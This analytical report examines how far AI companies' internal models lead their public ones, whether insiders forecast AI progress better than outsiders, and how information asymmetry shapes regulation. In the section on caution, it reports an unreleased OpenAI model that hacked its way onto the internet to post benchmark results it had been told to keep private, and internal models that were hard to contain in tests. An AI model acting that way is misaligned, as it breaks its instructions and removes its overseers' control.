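| Anthropic's earlier trend × 1.9 | 25.8 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's earlier trend × 3 | 40.8 | 1.5 |

The same gap can therefore mean six weeks or more than four months. The comparison is approximate because a point on one company's version of the index may not equal a point on another's.

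Dividing the capability gap between internal and public models by a rate of improvement converts it into time. When internal models speed up first, the result depends on which rate is used. Dividing by the faster, internal rate shows how long ago the company had a model as good as today's best public one. Dividing by the slower, public rate shows how long the public will wait for a model as good as the company's best today, assuming public progress does not also speed up. With Anthropic's figures, the first would be 2.3 months and the second 4.4 months.

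Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, and METR's report in November still described it as unreleased. The model was also better than any public one, so if staff could use it soon after training ended, the public was at least three months behind. The shortest lags in the table therefore look unlikely for this model, but one model is weak evidence about the average.

The gap also varies around its average. It shrinks when a company releases a model and grows as the next one improves in private, so just before a release it may be well over five points. Faster progress widens the gap for any given delay. A four-month lag leaves the public 4.5 points behind at Anthropic's old rate of progress and 8.6 points behind at the new one. A government that keeps the same access arrangements could therefore know less each year about what companies can do.

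### Why Anthropic cannot stand for the industry

METR studied only Anthropic, whose speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' were. A company that is catching up can double its own pace without the industry's best models improving any faster. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Catching up is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but the factor of 1.9 still describes only Anthropic.

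Epoch AI looked for a speed-up across developers by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and testing how well each curve predicted results Epoch had held back. Progress on three of the four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizons, had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports the view that AI progress has quickened in general, but it does not confirm that other companies also doubled their pace after October 2025, or that they did so by using AI in their research.

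Two companies that improve equally fast can have very different gaps between their internal and public models. One might release its best model as soon as testing ends, while the other keeps a model for its own researchers for half a year. To estimate the lag at Google or xAI, a government would need each model's scores on a common set of tests and the date the company's employees got access to it.

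### Caution or private advantage

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

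OpenAI had already given an example of what the employees feared. In July, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described an unreleased model that OpenAI had pulled back over safety concerns. The company had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them. A company that delays such a model gives up sales and lets competitors get ahead with customers. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the delay of Mythos among the costly steps his company has taken for safety. Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them.

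The case for suspecting such motives predates these models. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya argued in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers) that the most capable AI was becoming hidden from the public and policymakers. They accepted that months of testing before release were good, but worried that a model able to do research is worth more to its developer if competitors cannot use it. As models get better at research, developers gain more by keeping them private and might never release some important ones.

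They also thought that secrecy made two dangers worse. The first was that a foreign government trying to reach the frontier would steal an internal model, because a model would be months out of date by the time it was released. Google had described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second of RAND's five levels, the fifth of which is meant to withstand the world's best attackers. The second danger was that an unreliable or sabotaged model could pass hidden flaws on to the successors it helped to train.

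The argument about research has held up well, since Anthropic now gets much of its speed-up from AI. The prediction about hoarding is harder to judge. Developers need revenue from customers to pay for computing power, and a company that stops selling its best models risks losing those customers to a competitor that still sells its own. A widening gap between internal and public models would not confirm the prediction, because a company might be holding models back out of caution rather than secrecy.

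How a company uses a model during the delay is more revealing. If it fears that the model is out of control, it should restrict its own researchers as well as the public. OpenAI did some of this in August, when it moved work on GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments and temporarily cut the computing power for training it. But Anthropic's staff were using the company's best unreleased model in October and reporting enormous gains from it. This may be innocent, because a model can be safe enough for supervised engineers and still too dangerous to sell to the public. Anthropic still gained a research advantage, whether or not it meant to.

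Governments cause some of the delay. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*, the White House used emergency powers in mid-2026 to hold up the most advanced models, which delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, warned that holding models back for several weeks would probably be bad for American innovation. Delaney and Acharya suggested that security firms could use the time before release to find and repair software flaws with the newest models, before attackers could get anything as good. Anthropic's partners did roughly this with Mythos Preview the following spring.

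## Whether inside forecasts are more accurate

The record so far does not show that staff at AI companies forecast AI progress better than outsiders, even though they can use models months before the public. Company leaders have made few predictions that can be scored, and some of those were wrong. Outsiders have been wrong in both directions, most recently by underestimating progress in 2026. Early access has clearly helped people judge what the newest models can do and how quickly they are improving, but there is much less evidence that it helps anyone forecast progress years ahead.

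### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of inside and outside forecasts needs a date, an outcome that both sides would accept, and an answer to the same question from someone outside the company at about the same time.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks questions of this kind in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey of experts and proven forecasters that it repeats every month or so. In one round, it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by various dates. A mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model Claude then answered the question by proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. By contrast, people could argue for years about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was right when he forecast in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost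 all things" by 2026 or 2027.

Good forecasts also include probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an insider gives each of a series of events a 60% chance and an outsider gives each 40%. If an event happens, the insider scores 0.16 and the outsider 0.36, and the scores are reversed if it doesn't. If 60% of the events happen, the insider's probability was exactly right, but the insider's average score is only 0.04 better, at 0.24 against 0.28. It would take about a hundred unrelated questions to distinguish an advantage that small from luck. Company leaders have made only a handful of checkable predictions, mostly without probabilities and mostly about the same thing.

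### The companies' record

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. That period ends in a few months. The Riemann proof is evidence for the forecast, although a mathematician guided part of the work.

It is much harder to show that AI has reached that level in most disciplines. In August 2026, only about a quarter of Anthropic's staff thought a current AI system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten expected one to be able to by 2027. So about half a year before the forecast's deadline, most staff did not think AI could yet do work well below Nobel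 Prize level. The forecast may still prove right, or only slightly early, but it has not come true yet.

Predictions about the near future are easier to check. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. It wasn't, and more than a year later Anthropic still put Claude's share of its own new code at more than 80%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* (2026). Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, the best models still failed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a few hours. Amodei's error was less serious than Musk's, because a government that planned for Amodei's forecast would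 have been better prepared for 2026 than one that dismissed it.

OpenAI has the clearest apparent success. In October 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says it met the goal on time. But OpenAI decided what counted as an intern, kept the records and announced the result. The following month, its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and whether that is good enough for an intern depends on the job. OpenAI could also move people and computing power to meet the goal. Meeting it suggests that the company understood its own project well enough to plan a year ahead, but not necessarily that it could predict what a competitor's model, or AI in general, would do.

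### Deadlines that have not passed

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its institute, has made some of the most specific predictions. In May 2026 he told Axios that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Mediafax's *Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii în următorii ani* reports that he also said in a lecture at Oxford that AI could help people make a Nobel-worthy discovery within 12 months. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* adds his timelines for companies run by AI and for humanoid robots.

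| Open claim | Source | Deadline | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches Nobel winners in most disciplines | Anthropic, March 2025 | Early 2027 | No agreed test covers most disciplines |
| AI helps make a Nobel-worthy discovery | Clark, May 2026 | May 2027 | Prize committees often wait years |
| Companies run only by AI earn millions of dollars | Clark, May 2026 | November 2027 | People may still own or supervise them |
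| An automated AI researcher | OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 | OpenAI sets the standard |
| Two-legged robots help tradespeople | Clark, May 2026 | May 2028 | A trial on one building site might count |
| A model fully trains its successor (over 60%) | Clark, May 2026 | End of 2028 | Most of the evidence will be private |

Only the last claim includes a number, so only that one can be scored properly. On a loose reading, the Nobel prediction had come true before Clark made it, because researchers at Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

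Clark's colleagues may be more cautious than he is. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查*, the median Anthropic employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. People would still be needed for the other 5% two years after Clark's date.

### AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast from outside the companies. It is not a pure test of what outsiders can do, because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024. But his best-known success, the blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", came before he had any inside information. OpenAI hired him about a year after he wrote it. The admiring *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed.

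In early 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that the quantities in it had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions of events held up, but it put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the group now thinks the lead was two months at most.

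The grade also depends on which version of the forecast one scores. The group had shared a graph of time horizons that contained an error. AI models advanced at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasting model behind it. A strict scorer would use the graph that people saw.

*AI 2027* predicted that AI would be speeding up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. When the group graded its own forecast, it thought this part was running late. After METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Mowshowitz put events several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is inexact because METR measured all of Anthropic's progress and attributed only part of the speed-up to AI. Time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete, suggest that progress is behind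 the scenario. A central version of the forecast predicted that models would complete three-week tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but the best public models complete 27-hour tasks 50% of the time.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

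Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive by 2027. A scorecard with the same title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of the essay's main predictions. Three were on track, four were open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. Aschenbrenner's knowledge of how one leading company worked was little help in predicting how well developers elsewhere would keep up. *AI 2027* similarly overestimated the leading company's head start.

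### Panels and trend lines

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The panel's experts are not all outsiders, since 57 of the 277 in the round on scientific discovery worked in industry.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, on METR's benchmark. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours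 and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate from 2025. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* had already put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours would have given a forecast of nearly eight hours by the end of December. This simple public trend line was higher than all three medians, and the early result suggests that it was more accurate. It also did better than its author's own expectation that the trend would slow.

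Inside access would have helped here. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, eight weeks before the survey opened. They could have run it on similar tasks and seen that a forecast of about three hours for December was too low. But this would only have required measuring a model that already existed.

The panel's longer forecasts cannot be scored yet. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Naam's projection from OpenAI's index scores already gives nearly nine hours, so both dates look late. Assuming AGI comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 is much earlier, but the panel's definition is stricter. It requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly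 non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost.

Outsiders had also overestimated some progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

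### Who expected the acceleration of 2026

Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, had expected AI companies to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR's central estimate was about 2, and Greenblatt's highest figure is at the bottom of the range METR considered plausible. Both Greenblatt and METR's team study AI progress professionally.

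Anthropic came closer when it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. But Anthropic was estimating its current pace from data it already had, while Greenblatt was predicting without that data. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's records, METR's staff reached a higher figure than the company had published. The advantage came from the records, which people outside the company could also learn from.

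Mowshowitz goes further and thinks others should have believed the people inside the companies, who had long been warning that progress was about to speed up. Their warnings deserve more weight after 2026, but some of the same people had also predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. A forecaster who always expects acceleration will be right when it comes, so being right doesn't by itself show that the forecaster can predict its timing.

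### Was Mythos a surprise?

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues that people who followed AI closely had little reason to be surprised by Mythos. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he writes that the model was "right about on trend" for its size and computing power, and that people had been forecasting for years that AI would hack at an expert level.

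*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump in capability between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. The 87-hour figure is well above METR's range for an early version of Mythos Preview, although the later version was stronger.

The two accounts are compatible. Suppose a capability index rises by five points with every tenfold increase in computing power, and companies normally take a year to make that increase. If one company makes it in two months, it gains the five points in that time. Its new model is then on the trend line in a graph of capability against computing power, but ten months ahead of the trend in a graph of capability against time.

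Ball made his argument after Anthropic had announced the model, and he gives neither figures nor an earlier dated forecast. His argument would therefore fail the test for a scoreable prediction, but it still helps to identify what insiders knew. An outsider could have estimated what a much larger training run would produce, but only Anthropic and those it told knew when the run would take place and how large it would be. An insider's advantage in forecasting Mythos would have come mainly from knowing the run's timing and size, rather than from a better theory of how AI improves.

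### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of Anthropic's employees with those of the American public. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Of the employees, 91% expected that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public in the August survey and 44% in another survey in September.

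Staff and the American public largely agreed on what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought a current system could complete a professional scientific study. But 19% to 40% of the public, depending on the task, thought AI would never be able to do the task, compared with at most 2% of staff.

TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access explained the difference, it should also have affected answers about the present. That doesn't quite follow, because two people can agree on where AI stands while one knows more about how fast it is improving. Anthropic's staff often try unreleased models, and in the autumn of 2026 those models' scores distinguished a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration.

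Another plausible explanation is that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, where they mostly hear from colleagues who expect it too. Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks in 2030, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The figure was 28% among those who had never used it and 96% among Anthropic's staff. The survey can't separate the effects of knowledge, selection and familiarity, so it shows how far expectations differ but not who is right. Also, 91% agreement about the Nobel-level discovery doesn't mean a 91% chance of it, since each of those employees might think it only slightly more likely than not.

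Staff also answered questions on which they have no obvious advantage. Their median answers imply that the US economy will grow by 17.1% in 2030, while the public's imply 5.4%. The economy grew by 2.2% in 2025. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, argues that the company is about 18 months ahead of the rest of the economy in using AI, so what happens there may happen elsewhere later. That could well be true of other software companies, but Anthropic's experience is a weaker guide to hospitals or building sites, because people learn little from training AI models about how fast those workplaces will change.

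### Money, and who the forecast is for

AI companies gain when investors expect their models to improve quickly. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic had filed to go public days before it published its figures on how much code Claude writes, and that no outsider had audited those figures. Axios described Clark's institute and its warnings as partly "a positioning play", but added that this did not make them less real.

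In a safety report, a company may instead have an incentive to understate its progress, because if it reports a dangerous capability it may have to add expensive safeguards. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much the company's research had accelerated. A company can therefore overstate progress to one audience and understate it to another without anyone lying, if employees choose between defensible figures with a particular reader in mind.

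How a company asks a question can also affect the answer, as shown by the staff survey that METR criticized in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to help, so it relied mainly on the survey's 16 responses to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

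Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant and concluded that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Following up only on worrying answers can make the result look safer but hardly more dangerous. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and included a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

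METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research. It objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing any researcher. By October, METR had found roughly this at Anthropic, where most of the gain came from AI assisting people. Anthropic had been right in February about the immediate danger, but had put too much weight on a question about replacing researchers.

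### Why people misjudge their own productivity

The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them is now mostly out of date. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

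The original result was for AI tools from early 2025. METR's newer data, discussed in its February 2026 progress report, pointed to more of a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made a fair comparison harder. The original result doesn't show how much AI helps developers now, but it is still a good reason to check people's impressions of their own speed against a measurement.

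Even accurate answers about speed can mislead. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, because this can differ from how much faster they worked. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive data display in an hour, 16 times faster than the two working days it would otherwise have taken. If the researcher wouldn't have built the display without AI, and it is only slightly useful, the research has hardly advanced.

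Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure for Mythos Preview raises the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding interpretation, under which Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current position and having no AI but technical employees who all work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

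## How better information becomes influence over regulation

A company can influence regulation without forecasting well if it has information about AI models that officials need and lack. How much influence this gives a frontier developer depends partly on whether officials can check what it tells them and partly on whether they take its motives into account.

### What counts as regulatory capture

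The economist George Stigler wrote the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. His central claim was that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although hardly anyone now discusses capture without citing his article.

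Stigler treated regulation as something companies buy. Only a government can force people to obey, so companies give politicians campaign money, jobs and help turning out voters in return for the use of that power. They would rather have barriers to new competitors than subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The public bears the cost, but each voter loses so little that few bother to learn about it.

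His evidence was weak. He found, for instance, that American states in the 1930s set tighter limits on truck weights where railway routes were short and trucks competed with trains. The railways' influence could explain this, but so could concern for safety, since states with long railway routes may also have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Claims about companies' influence on AI law have the same problem, because a rule that suits Anthropic or OpenAI may also suit the public.

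Later definitions of capture vary in strictness. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, distinguishes a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of government intervention, from a narrow one, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that supervises it. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a stricter definition, in which an industry's intent and actions repeatedly move regulation away from the public interest. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, count an outcome as capture only if the policy goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it, so persuading a government to pass a good law does not qualify.

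### Advice from a company that wants laxer rules

In Stigler's theory, companies gain influence by providing money and votes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case in which one side can offer only information and its interests differ from the decision-maker's.

Suppose the danger of a new model is a number between 0 and 1. The company knows the number, but the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, and its loss is the square of the difference between the two. The company wants rules 0.1 laxer, so at a danger of 0.6 it wants a strictness of 0.5. The company sends the regulator a message that the regulator can't check, and the regulator then sets the rules.

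An exact report from the company is no use to the regulator here. If the regulator believed every report, the company would report a danger of 0.5 when the true figure was 0.6. If the regulator expected this and added 0.1 to every report, the company would start subtracting 0.2, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting.

A vague report can work. Let the company say only whether the danger is below or above some cut-off c. If the regulator hears "below", its best choice is the middle of that range, c/2. If it hears "above", its best choice is (1 + c)/2. The company has no reason to lie as long as it is indifferent between the two rules when the danger is exactly c. At that point it wants a strictness of c − 0.1, which must lie halfway between them:

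c − 0.1 = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

The solution is c = 0.7. The regulator sets a strictness of 0.35 when it hears "below 0.7" and 0.85 when it hears "above 0.7". If the danger is 0.65, the company wants a strictness of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so it truthfully answers "below". If the danger is 0.8, it wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully answers "above".

The company cannot credibly say anything more precise than that. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the general rule that, in this kind of problem, each range must differ in width from the next by four times the disagreement, a difference of 0.4 here. Two ranges with widths of 0.7 and 0.3 fit the rule. Three ranges would need widths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, which is impossible because a width cannot be negative.

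Even vague advice helps the regulator a lot. The two messages cut its average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The average strictness of the rules is 0.5 with or without the advice, because a regulator that knows how far the company's interests differ from its own allows for the difference. Its rules are still less accurate than they would be if the company shared its aims. If the regulator wrongly believed that the company did share them, it would take exact reports at face value and set nearly every rule 0.1 too low.

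The model also suggests how regulatory capture could happen even with an honest regulator. If the regulator let the company write the rules, they would always be 0.1 too lax, but they would use everything the company knows. The regulator's loss would be 0.1², or 0.01, a third of what it loses by listening and then deciding for itself. So delegation is better unless the company wants much laxer rules than the regulator does. If the company wanted rules 0.3 laxer, no message from it would be credible, and the regulator would lose 0.09 by letting it write the rules, slightly more than by deciding with no information.

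All this assumes that the company knows the danger, that it can lie without consequences, and that the regulator knows exactly how biased the company is. None of these assumptions holds very well for AI. Developers are often unsure how dangerous their own models are. They deal with the same officials repeatedly, so a company caught lying would face consequences later. And officials may be poor judges of a company's bias, particularly when the company says it wants stricter rules.

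### When silence is bad news

A company has less to gain from being vague if the regulator can check what it says. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie about it. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the exact number.

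Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman choosing which facts to report, and gave a regulated company and its regulator as another example. If communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can tell when facts are being withheld, the decision-maker's best policy is extreme suspicion, and the company's best reply is to disclose everything. Grossman asked whether mandatory disclosure laws add anything to laws against fraud, and under his assumptions they don't.

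Those assumptions fail for AI. Apples are easy to count, whereas checking a claim about a model takes access, expertise and often weeks of testing. The regulator may also not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has run a test that measures its model's danger exactly, and that the company wants the danger to look as low as possible. It will publish any result below about 0.59 and hide the rest. The regulator can't tell a hidden result from a test that nobody ran, so it assumes a danger of about 0.59 when a company stays silent. A company that knows its model is at 0.95 can therefore make it look safer by saying nothing. Requiring every company to run the test would remove the regulator's doubt about whether a result exists.

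Companies can also have innocent reasons for silence. Anthropic would have wanted to keep its commercial secrets out of METR's report whatever they showed, so a reader who followed Milgrom's advice and assumed the worst about its redactions could have been wrong.

Grossman's buyer can also refuse to buy. An American agency that assumes the worst when a developer stays silent has no general power to stop the release, so its suspicion puts little pressure on the developer. A regulator that had to approve each model, as drug regulators approve medicines, could withhold approval until it saw the results.

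*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most theoretical work on direct communication in one of these two families. AI companies' statements to governments are a mixture of both. Officials can check a benchmark score if they have the model, but they can't easily check a statement like Anthropic's in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. That was a "below the line" message, and it hid how close to the line the company privately thought it was.

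### Setting the agenda

The best evidence on how AI companies use such advantages is the interview study by Wei and colleagues. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

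| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
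| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the coverage that officials see |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Those who worried about it mostly feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. The counts reflect what a small group of informed people had noticed and do not measure how much each channel changed any law. The interviews also took place before the main fights over state AI laws.

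Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 patterns of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common patterns were arguing that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation, and breaking existing law or interpreting it in contested ways. They chose articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, when lobbying was most likely to make the news. The total is therefore a poor measure of how common capture is, and the arguments reported in the articles may not have changed policy.

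One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, explained why companies like to argue about technical details. The staffer compared it to debating military strategy with the military, which has all the statistics and can produce more. Other groups with a stake in the decision then have little to add. Officials need the technical details to write a law that works, so this sort of influence is hard to refuse. The executives have been teaching members of Congress about AI in case of a catastrophe, according to Axios, and they are offering knowledge that Congress lacks.

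Industry has more lobbyists and more meetings with officials, as well as more information. In 2023, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, and companies or their associations took part in 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission.

### Drafting the law

Busy legislators welcome a finished proposal. Anthropic published one in June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026). It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

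These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework and certify every year that they had followed it. They would also publish a risk report every six months, report serious incidents to the government within 15 days, and let an independent evaluator see the unredacted documents and the most capable models. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it replaced them with rules at least as strict.

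Much of this would be uncomfortable for Anthropic. Under the proposal, a reader of the public risk report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who had seen everything. Anthropic's report two months later did not obviously meet that standard, because METR agreed that the risk was low but found that the public version understated the speed-up.

Other parts suit the company. It already publishes safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, so a law built around them would be easier for it to comply with than one based on a different idea of safety. The company would also get an official channel for reporting distillation attacks.

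The most important part of Anthropic's proposal for information asymmetry is an optional limit on the agency's discretion. Under this limit, the agency could act only if a company had failed to produce the required documents, if the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic proposed the limit to prevent political abuse, a reasonable worry for a company that the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk three months earlier. But the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk, even if its staff knew better than the company and the evaluator. Anthropic says that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself, which would mostly solve this problem.

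Amodei gives his reasons for the proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside it. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic strongly suspected where AI was heading but could not say exactly what form the dangers would take, so it asked only for transparency. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that it was time for binding rules like those for aircraft. He also said the company would spend substantial money to support its proposals. Legislators who wanted to argue for different rules would need comparable knowledge of frontier models, which few of them have.

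### Moving the yardstick

Companies influence regulation even when they write only their own policies, because lawmakers borrow from those policies. Under the EU's code of practice, developers define their own risk tiers based on what their models can do. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would certify that it had followed its own safety framework. If a law punishes a company for breaking a promise, the company can change its legal duty by rewriting the promise.

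Anthropic's rewriting of its weapons threshold in May 2026 shows how this could happen. Bello quotes CeSIA, a French non-profit: "A safety floor that each lab can move on its own isn't a floor." The episode is better evidence of a weakness in the system than of bad faith, because Anthropic had publicly admitted that a new model arguably met the old wording, which a company trying to hide the problem would not have done.

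Governments change their rules too. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained above a certain amount of computing power. China's final rules of 2023 exempted unreleased systems that the draft had covered. But a government usually has to change its rules in public, and opponents can demand its reasons. When a company changes a threshold, its own staff may be the only people who can tell whether the new one is better, since they have seen the test results.

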